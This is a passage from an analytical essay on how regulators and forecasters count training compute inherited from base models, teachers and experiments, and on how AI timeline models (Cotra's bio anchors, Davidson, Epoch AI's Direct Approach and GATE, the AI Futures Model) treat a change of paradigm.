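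These results count against the view that language models can only recombine what they have read. They count less against the view of Byrnes, who by February 2026 had stopped predicting that language models would plateau. His test is whether millions of them, sealed off for thousands of years with no new human data, would keep building new concepts on top of old ones as humanity did. Proving a famous conjecture falls short of that test, because the proof builds on human mathematics and humans chose the statement to be proved. Still, imitation has gone much further than many people expected, which should lower anyone's confidence that language models will soon stop improving.

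To explain why nobody had yet discovered the brain's algorithm, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that could have an elegant solution and still defeat everyone for a long time, even with a $1 million prize. He expected language models to help find the algorithm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. AI has since helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, so it looks more plausible that AI will play a larger role in finding the successor to language models.

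Recursive Superintelligence, which Tian and seven others founded in 2026, is putting $650 million into AI that does AI research. In June, Tian rated the technology 1 or 2 out of 10. Core Automation also plans to automate its own research. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that a scaled-up language model wouldn't have to be able to learn continually, because it might invent a method for continual learning by doing AI research. He doesn't expect this soon, since the model would have to come up with ideas outside its own paradigm. Silver expects the whole approach to fail. A new learning algorithm is also harder to check than a proof, because a program can verify each step of a proof in minutes, while an algorithm may look useless until someone has used it to train a model at scale.

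If language models did speed up the search for a successor, the successor would depend on them even if it used none of their weights or outputs. Suppose that finding the new method takes 1,000 researcher-years, so 100 researchers would need ten years. If language models add the equivalent of 900 researchers after two years, the remaining 800 researcher-years take less than ten months. Real research doesn't divide up this neatly, but in this example the successor arrives about seven years earlier because of the compute that developers used for language models, even though its inherited compute is zero with or without their help.

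## Rules for counting inherited compute

One could reasonably count the compute used to train language models toward a successor, even if those models only helped to invent it. Ordinary models raise similar questions, which researchers and lawmakers have settled in different ways.

Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning. Some of the training data is synthetic and has been kept private. It comes from a teacher model that the same developer trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and generating it took another 10²³ FLOP. Depending on the counting rule, the finished model's training compute ranges from 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to more than 1.13 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

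### What each rule includes

Epoch AI's database adds the base model's pretraining to the reinforcement learning, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and also lists the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP separately. Epoch AI leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is under 1% of the total here but was about 25% of the pretraining compute for Microsoft's Phi-4. Unlike the compute total, the database's training time excludes time spent on a previously published base model, according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields. Dividing total compute by training time can therefore make a fine-tuning run look much faster than it was.

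California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives the same total. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about eight times the example's total. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. That list doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review, so the scope may change.

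The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to train any existing weights they start from. They should also count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers need not count exploratory research or the training of teacher models or reward models.

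The example's total under these guidelines is 1.31 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold, although the base model alone, at exactly 10²⁵, is not. Providers should estimate the total before pretraining starts, so a developer that already planned the reinforcement learning would have to notify the Commission at that stage. However, the guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so the actual compute behind a reported 1.31 × 10²⁵ could be anywhere from about 0.92 × 10²⁵ to 1.70 × 10²⁵.

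The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

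Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute that a developer uses to produce the finished system, including the teacher's training. This brings the example's total to 1.131 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They exempt open resources that the developer gets for free and work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse images out of the data.

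They mainly aim to close what they call the distillation loophole. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, so a rule that counts only the student's own training can miss nearly all the compute behind its abilities. Casper and colleagues credited a draft of the Commission's guidelines with counting teacher models. The final version excludes the teachers' training, which is 88% of the larger total in this example.

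The broadest rules count all the compute in a model's causal history. The AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page lists one such proposal, by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple. It would count the compute behind base models and any models that may have written training data, then the compute behind those models' own inputs, and so on. A developer could stop tracing inputs only at random numbers or data that provably existed before September 2021. Under this rule, the example's total would be at least 1.131 × 10²⁶ FLOP, plus any compute the teacher had inherited.

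Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* also includes the compute a model uses to produce an output. Under its definition, an earlier computation counts if changing its result could have changed the output. Read literally, the definition covers an experiment that led an engineer to choose one setting over another.

| Rule | What it counts in the example | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
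| Epoch AI's database | Base model, reinforcement learning | 1.30 × 10²⁵ |
| California's SB 53 | Base model, reinforcement learning | 1.30 × 10²⁵ |
| EU guidelines | The same, plus running the teacher | 1.31 × 10²⁵ |
| Casper and colleagues | The same, plus training the teacher | 1.131 × 10²⁶ |
| Dalrymple's causal history | The same, plus anything the teacher inherited | at least 1.131 × 10²⁶ |

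An older American proposal would also have given 1.3 × 10²⁵. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggested in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning should be included once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. The reinforcement learning here used 30%, so it would have been included.

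### When different companies do the work

Under a separate EU test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of 10²⁵ FLOP is 3.33 × 10²⁴. The reinforcement learning and synthetic data together use 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under that threshold.

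The same model can therefore fall under the systemic-risk rules if one company does all the work but not if two companies split it. In the split case, the first company's base model reaches but doesn't exceed the 10²⁵ threshold, and the second company doesn't count as a provider. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and it calls the one-third test only an indicative criterion.

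The result changes again if the second company doesn't know how much compute the base model took and can't estimate it. The limit for a base model that isn't classed as a systemic risk then becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, and the reinforcement learning used 90 times that much.

The European Commission set its limit for modifications at one-third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. In 2025 it expected few modifications to exceed the limit. Cursor's added training for Composer 2.5 took about 5.7 times as much compute as training the Kimi models it built on, or 17 times the limit.

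Ownership makes an even bigger difference under the rule that Casper and colleagues propose. If the base model and the teacher were both free downloads from other developers, only the reinforcement learning and the running of the teacher would count. The total would fall by a factor of about 36, from 1.131 × 10²⁶ to 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest total under any rule in the table. They would exclude free resources because anyone can already use them and their records are often poor. A developer might exploit this by publishing its own base model just before building on it, so they suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so.

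Dalrymple's rule would count those downloads in full, but it would be very hard to apply to web text, because a developer would have to add the training compute of every language model whose output it had collected. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The exemption makes the total less complete, but a developer can calculate it.

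### One base model with many descendants

Suppose the developer builds three models on the same base, each with its own 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Including the base's 10²⁵ FLOP, each model's total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the three totals gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer used 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP because it pretrained the base only once.

Dividing the base model's compute equally among its descendants would count it only once in the sum. With three descendants, each would get a third of the base, for a total of about 6.3 × 10²⁴. But each model's total would fall whenever the developer released another one, even though the existing models had not changed. With a hundred descendants, each total would be only 3.1 × 10²⁴. This is a sensible way to share out costs, but it would make a bad safety threshold because a developer could get under it by releasing more models.

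Keeping a record of training runs and adding each run once is safer. Epoch AI's database has separate columns for base model and fine-tuning compute, which allow this in principle, but many entries are missing. It lists a base for 709 of its 3,731 models and fine-tuning compute for only 260, so at least 449 models have a known base but no figure for the compute their developers added.

Counting by training run also works for models that helped train each other. Casper and colleagues object that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out DeepSeek-R1, which they say helped train it. But R1 started from V3's base model, so adding R1's full total to V3's would count V3's pretraining twice.

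For legal purposes, the European Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pretraining run as the same model. This avoids repeating the paperwork for every version, but if a provider builds three separate versions, it is somewhat unclear whether the compute used for their added training stages should be combined into one total. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might do better to regulate developers or families of models.

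### Discarded runs and experiments

Developers often train several versions and release the best. If the developer in the example did four reinforcement learning runs and discarded three, the discarded runs used another 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Casper and colleagues would count this, for a total of 1.221 × 10²⁶. The EU guidelines are harder to apply because they include compute spent on discarded synthetic samples but exclude compute that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", and a discarded run could resemble either.

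If three of four training runs fail, whether the failed runs count toward the compute the model required depends on why they failed. If the three used a bad setting, the next developer can avoid it and needs only one run. If all four used the same settings and three had unlucky random seeds, the next developer should expect to need about four runs as well.

Experiments are a much larger omission. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu calculated each cost estimate from the run's FLOP, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed a run usually achieves, and the hourly price of a chip.

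| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to things like experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The share spent on final runs is least certain for MiniMax, because about 40% of its final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share would be about 12%, though this is probably too low because the spending total still includes video research.

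If the developer in the example divided its spending as OpenAI did, final training of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would imply research and development worth about 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same price. That is slightly more than the total with the teacher included. The real number of operations would be lower, because chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run. Some of the research would also serve later models. The two totals overlap, since an unreleased teacher is part of the developer's research spending.

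A company behind the leaders can copy what worked and skip many of the experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

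A newcomer that can't get the base model or the teacher's outputs from anyone else needs 1.131 × 10²⁶ FLOP, plus the compute for any experiments it can't avoid. If it can download both models, it needs 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No single total in the table covers both situations, but a newcomer could add up the parts it needs from the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues want developers to file.

An incumbent that already owns the base model and the teacher also needs only 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the new stage. Its main uncertainty is how many experiments it must run to make the stage work. Epoch AI's fine-tuning column gives the closest published figure, but leaves out the experiments and the synthetic data.

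Regulators need a total that reflects a model's capabilities and that a developer can't easily manipulate. The biggest gap in the EU and California rules is the compute used to train a developer's own private teacher model. This gap is easy to fill because the developer knows how much compute it used. But adding all of the teacher's training compute can badly overstate what a small student can do. A student trained with 10²² FLOP from a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, even if it ran on a phone and performed far below its teacher. It would make more sense to treat a large inherited total as a reason to test the student than as proof that it is dangerous. Epoch AI, writing with staff at Google DeepMind, also recommends combining compute figures with evaluations.

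A forecaster estimating when the first system of some kind will arrive should count each run the developer couldn't do without, and count it only once. This includes the teacher model's training if nothing else could supply the data. Counting every run that contributed to the system is too broad for this purpose, because developers may not have needed all the compute they used.

The requirement also has to cover the same kinds of compute as the forecaster's estimate of what is available. Epoch AI's figures for past training runs leave out teacher models and experiments, so comparing a projection of those figures with a requirement that includes both would make the forecast too late. The forecast would be too early if it compared all the chips a company owns with a requirement that covers only the final run. Figures from OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that only about a tenth to a quarter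 of research compute would be available for final runs.

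## How timeline models treat inherited compute

A timeline model uses a compute requirement to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. The forecaster estimates how much training compute advanced AI would need with known methods, projects how much compute the largest training run will use each year, adjusts that projection for better algorithms, and finds the first year in which the adjusted amount reaches the requirement. None of the best-known models has a separate entry for compute inherited from an older method, which is instead included implicitly in the requirement, the compute projection and the adjustment for algorithms.

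That adjustment uses effective compute:

E = A × C

C is the physical compute of the training run, A is a multiplier for better algorithms, and E is the product of A and C. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains A with a curve that relates compute to capability. A better algorithm reaches each level of capability with less compute, which shifts the curve left, and A is the size of the shift. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that 2020 methods would have needed 10²⁸ FLOP to match, then A is 100 and E is 10²⁸. In these models, advanced AI arrives when E reaches the requirement.

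### What a change of method does to the date

Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold a year and algorithms stay the same. Growing by a factor F then takes

log F ÷ log 4 years.

| Change of method | Factor | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| A new stage uses as much compute as the old requirement | 2 | Half a year later than before |
| A new stage uses 5.7 times the old requirement, as in Composer 2.5 | 6.7 | 1.4 years later than before |
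| A reset to a method that needs 100 times today's largest run | 100 | 3.3 years from now |
| A reset to a method that needs less than today's largest run | under 1 | No wait for compute once someone finds the method |

The first two rows add time to the old date, while the last two replace it. If the old method needed 1,024 times the compute of today's largest run, it was five years away. Doubling that requirement extends the wait to five and a half years, but resetting to a method that needs 100 times the compute of today's largest run shortens it to 3.3 years.

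That assumes someone already has the new method. If no one does, advanced AI arrives only once both the method and enough compute are available. If finding the method takes four years, the largest run will have grown 256-fold by then, so a method that needs 100 times the compute of today's largest run causes no further delay.

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. A forecast that counted only pretraining would have been less than a month too early.

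Better algorithms shorten all these delays if they also work for the new method. If A grows threefold a year, E grows twelvefold, so doubling the compute requirement delays the method by about three months, and a hundredfold increase delays it by 1.9 years. But some algorithmic improvements work for only one kind of network, and a method that can't use them is delayed until physical compute grows enough.

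### Requirements taken from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" set the pattern for later models. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods and when a developer could afford that much. She combined several guesses about the requirement, including the compute a human brain performs in a lifetime and all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolution. She gave most of the weight to estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. These estimates depended on whether the network had to learn tasks that take seconds or months, because longer tasks need more compute per example.

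This forecast could account for a change of method in two places. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's distinction between steady algorithmic progress and "breakthrough" progress, which would turn an impossible training task into a feasible one. Cotra's framework also allows for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 methods, according to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post about a later model. In that case, the forecast gives no date until someone finds a better method.

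Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, which now looks much too late. The main error was underestimating steady algorithmic progress, the part Cotra had spent the least time on and had based mainly on a study of image classifiers. The forecast assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but a 2025 review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data and projections, put the figure at 200%. At that rate, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Going from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁶ takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

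*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶. As AI automates more research, software and hardware improve faster, which brings the median date forward from 2053 to 2043. Crox reran the model with the faster growth rates and got 2030.

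Davidson assumes that all progress comes from improving and scaling up current machine learning, which rules out a change of method. In the model, every better algorithm raises A. The model also leaves out data and training environments, so it can't represent a method that needs little compute but a new kind of experience.

What counts as a 2020 method is less clear. Davidson's definition gives the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with the larger amount of compute before they design the training run. OpenAI applied preference training to GPT-3 within two years and released its first reasoning model within about four. Both methods could therefore count either as part of the original requirement or as later algorithmic progress. A forecaster would count the same improvement twice by lowering the requirement because of these methods and also raising A.

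The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's whole approach. He expected a new paradigm that no measure of algorithmic progress could capture, much as nobody could build an airplane in 1900 but people could in 1920. He also thought that new paradigms would speed AI up on balance. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page about an earlier discussion of Cotra's report, he reasoned that evolution found intelligence largely by blind chance, whereas a child learns efficiently from experience, and he expected new methods to become more like the child's learning. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such shift had happened by 2026. Yudkowsky was still right that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s if either deep learning or a new paradigm could get there sooner.

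### Requirements taken from text and from the economy

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, asks how well a model must predict text before its scientific writing is hard to tell from an expert's. It uses a scaling law for pretraining:

L = L₀ + 306 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

L is the model's loss, L₀ is the lowest loss any model could reach, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. The closer L is to L₀, the more text a judge needs to recognize that a machine wrote it.

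In the middle of Epoch AI's range, a human judge needs about 21,000 tokens. A perfect judge would need about 400, or 53 times fewer. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes about 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9), and each token supplies L − L₀ on average, so the model's loss must be within 2.2 ÷ 400 = 0.0055 of the minimum. The combination of N and D that achieves this with the least compute takes about 10³⁴ FLOP and about 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, more than 100,000 times as many tokens as K2's pretraining.

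Epoch AI treats a figure like this as a soft upper bound, because someone may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than imitating human text. It moves the whole range closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, by reducing the gap in orders of magnitude by two sevenths. That turns 10³⁴ into about 10³¹·⁴, nearly 400 times less. The forecast accounts for a different method only through this reduction, which is a judgement and isn't based on evidence about any particular successor. The model's median date was 2029, though Epoch AI presented it as an illustration rather than its overall view.

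The Direct Approach does not explicitly model post-training. It derives the compute requirement from pretraining alone and estimates the rate of algorithmic progress from image classifiers, adjusting for differences between fields. If reasoning training lets a model do scientific work without perfectly imitating scientific text, the pretraining scaling law overstates the compute required.

*GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, includes effective compute in a model of the world economy. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute. This lets AI automate more work, which pays for more investment. GATE tracks compute for training and for running AI separately, so it can represent some of the shift toward longer thinking. Users can most naturally enter a reset by changing the amount of effective compute that full automation requires. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI (AI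 that can do nearly all cognitive work) in 2034.

According to its documentation, GATE reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension, so it doesn't capture how an improvement may help large training runs more than small ones. Like Davidson's model, it also ignores the supply and quality of data.

### Requirements taken from capability trends

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model still uses effective compute, defined as the compute that today's training process would need to match a later AI system, but it bases the compute requirement on recent AI progress rather than on the brain.

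The first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The timeline model originally estimated when this would happen from time horizons, which the evaluation group METR measures. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecasters choose a time horizon long enough for an Automated Coder, extend the trend until it reaches that length, and use the effective compute projected for that point as the requirement.

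Choosing the required time horizon takes a lot of judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. This change and faster recent growth in time horizons moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. For the speed-up method, Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made coding twice as fast, that the amount by which this multiplier exceeded 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date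 of May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters' overall medians, assuming that developers go as fast as they can, ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts earlier again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening so soon. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. METR was uncertain about the twofold figure, however, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

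A trend in AI progress already includes inherited compute, because recent models were built on pretrained networks. Their progress reflects pretraining, reasoning training and synthetic data in whatever proportions developers used, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide which of these was necessary. But the forecaster also can't tell from the trend what would happen if one of them stopped growing. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that time horizons had started growing faster in 2024 because companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, and that growth might slow once reinforcement learning used most of their training compute. By November 2026, progress had sped up instead, at least at Anthropic.

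These forecasts represent a change of method as a change in the slope. Kokotajlo has considered giving new paradigms a fixed chance each year of changing the slope. In the August version of the model, a software improvement also takes effect only after a developer has trained a model with it, which makes very fast progress less likely. The same delay would apply to a new method that needed a large training run from random parameters.

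Capability trends also depend on compute through algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of experiments, which need compute. In this model, if compute for training and experiments grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. A forecaster therefore can't assume that algorithmic progress will continue at its old rate if compute growth slows. The result holds only if AI doesn't take over algorithmic research and keep progress going without more compute.

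### Post-training as compute and as algorithmic progress

Post-training counts toward both C and A under the definition of effective compute. C includes the operations it uses, and A includes any improvement beyond what the same number of operations would have produced under the old method.

Suppose reasoning training adds 10% to a model's compute and makes it as good as ten times the pretraining would have. Effective compute (E) rises tenfold and training compute (C) rises 1.1-fold, so efficiency (A = E ÷ C) rises about 9.1-fold. A forecaster who mistakenly multiplies the full tenfold gain by the added compute gets 11 instead of 10, a small error. With Composer 2.5's compute shares, C rises 6.7-fold. If E again rose tenfold, A would rise only 1.5-fold, and the same mistake would give 67 instead of 10. That would make a forecast about ten months too early if effective compute grows 10.7-fold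 a year.

A forecaster who records only pretraining compute makes a different mistake, crediting the whole gain to better algorithms even though part of it came from a training stage whose compute started very small and grew quickly. The estimate of effective compute (E) is correct for the present, but extending the rise in algorithmic efficiency (A) assumes that the stage's compute can keep growing as fast, which Ord's arithmetic makes doubtful.

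In the AI Futures Model, GPT-5 has about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. GPT-4 took on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took less than 10²⁷, so physical compute rose less than a hundredfold. The remaining factor of at least 100 must come from growth in A, the term that multiplies physical compute to give effective compute. Reasoning training probably accounts for a large part of that growth.

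| Model | Source of the requirement | Where a new method could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Estimates of the brain's compute | A breakthrough, or the chance that 2020 methods never suffice |
| Davidson | The same estimates | Nowhere, by assumption |
| Direct Approach | A scaling law for predicting text | A general reduction in the requirement |
| GATE | A setting that users can change | A different setting |
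| AI Futures Model | Trends in capability, coding speed and revenue | A change in the trend |

All five timeline models measure progress on a single continuous scale of effective compute. Only Cotra's explicitly allows for a target that the old method can't reach with any amount of effective compute.

### When no amount of old compute is enough

A forecaster calculates A by dividing the compute the old method would need to match the new one by the compute the new method uses. If the old method could never match the new one, A is undefined, and so is effective compute across the change in methods.

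Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms double in efficiency about every two and a half years, a 64-fold gain over 15 years. Taken literally, this implies that 2005 methods given 64 times the compute would match 2020 methods. On a narrow machine translation test, a phrase-based system trained on more text might have come closer to a neural one. But it could not have written a program, as GPT-3 could, however many phrases it counted. The value of A therefore depends on the task, and for some tasks no such value exists.

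A forum debate about Cotra's report raised the same problem. One participant asked what it means to measure the requirement in 2020 FLOP if 2020 algorithms run into steeply diminishing returns. Another replied that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough, and said that Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. If so, A is defined, but we can only guess its value because nobody can run the old method at that scale.

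Tom Davidson faced a similar question about *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, his paper with Houlden. He had described a new paradigm that brings massive progress without much increase in effective compute. A reader objected that this was impossible by definition, since any gain in capability counts as a gain in effective compute, unless the old method would need infinite compute to achieve it.

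Davidson answered that the size of the gain depends on which method's compute it is measured in. Suppose each doubling of compute under the new paradigm improves AI as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so it would improve AI as much as an increase of 1,000^3.3, or about 10¹⁰, does today. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that would amount to ten years of progress.

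This answer works when the two methods can reach the same levels of capability at different rates. But a forecaster still can't convert a requirement by dividing it by a fixed A. A target 10¹⁰ times beyond today's effective compute might need only ten times as much under the new method, and the ratio would be different for every other target. If the old method has a ceiling, even a variable conversion rate fails above it, and the forecaster needs a new requirement estimated from the new method.

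Timeline models can reduce this problem by tracking what AI can do separately from how much compute it needs. A single scale would hide the difference between a method that does old tasks with a tenth of the compute and one that does something new. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, makes this separation for AI research. More capable AI can take over more research tasks, while more efficient AI gets more work on those tasks from the same chips. In his model, progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware only if both improve fast enough, and faster improvement in one can't make up for slow improvement in the other. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

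### Algorithms that work better at scale

Effective compute can be misleading even when the old method has no ceiling, because A, the multiplier for algorithmic efficiency, may depend on C, the amount of physical compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that compared transformers with the recurrent networks they replaced. A recurrent network needed about 6 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and about 28 times as much to match one trained with 10¹⁷. If that trend continued, matching a transformer trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 13,000 times as much compute.

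A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress if training runs keep growing. The paper estimates that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the compute developers actually used, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, they became only 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the switch to transformers. These figures concern pretraining loss. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably depends on scale as well, because a weak model earns too few rewards, but it has no equivalent measurements.

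In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers what this means for a period in which AI improves its own algorithms while hardware stays nearly constant. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company trains with the 2026 algorithms using only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

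Davidson concludes that the bias is real but small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, during which compute doesn't grow much. This argument is reasonable for successive versions of one method, but it applies less well when comparing a mature method with a new one, where the relevant difference in scale can be many orders of magnitude.

A new method might be only slightly better than language models, or even worse, in the small experiments its inventors can run, but much better at the scale of a frontier run. A forecaster relying on small tests could then underestimate it. Large companies would also spot it more easily, since its advantage would be obvious in their bigger experiments. A method can also become less useful with scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering training data helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute.

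### Starting from the hardware that already exists

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) gives the best-known argument that forecasters can ignore most of these complications. It argues that companies will keep scaling language models for as long as that works. If it stops working, they will spend a few months trying alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and one will take over. Because the data centres already exist, Alexander expects progress to continue from where language models stopped, at about the same rate. The trend in language models would then be a good forecast of AI progress even if language models never reach AGI.

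Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something is likely to last about as long again as it has already lasted. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years. Modern deep learning has lasted 16 years, so a change of that size has a median wait of 16. A formula that matches these figures is

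chance of finding it within t years = t ÷ (T + t),

where T is the age of the current paradigm. For the transformer, the chance reaches 25% after three years, and for deep learning after a little over five. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should take the next three to five years seriously.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that finding a successor to the transformer takes more than 27 years. It gives only about a 5% chance of finding one within six months, which fits badly with the "few months of confusion" that Alexander expects. However, he regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. The number of AI researchers is growing quickly, AI is starting to do research itself, and many more researchers would look for alternatives if progress stalled. These are good reasons to expect the search to take less than nine years, but they don't show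 that it would take only months.

Machine translation supports the second half of the argument better than the first. The field switched to neural models quickly once they worked, but by then researchers had been trying to get them to work for more than two decades.

The existing hardware helps only if it can meet the new method's compute requirement. If that requirement is far below today's largest run, as Byrnes expects, scaling doesn't determine the date. If it is far above, developers get a head start from the existing data centres but still have to wait for more compute. The new method may also improve faster or slower with compute than language models do, as in Davidson's example, so progress won't necessarily resume at the old rate.

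Suppose language models stop improving today, and the method that replaces them is equally likely to need 1, 100 or 10,000 times the compute of today's largest training run. If the compute used in the largest runs still grows fourfold a year, enough will be available immediately, in 3.3 years or in 6.6 years, respectively. The formula gives a 36% chance that someone finds the method within five years. Enough compute will be available by then in the first two cases, so the chance of having both the method and the compute is two thirds of 36%, or 24%.

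If investors lose confidence when language models stall and training runs stop growing, only the first case works, and the chance falls to 12%. Alexander's forecast therefore depends on companies continuing to build data centres while they look for a new method. The forecast is most likely to hold if they find that method before language models stall, or if it builds on language models and the old investment keeps paying for itself.
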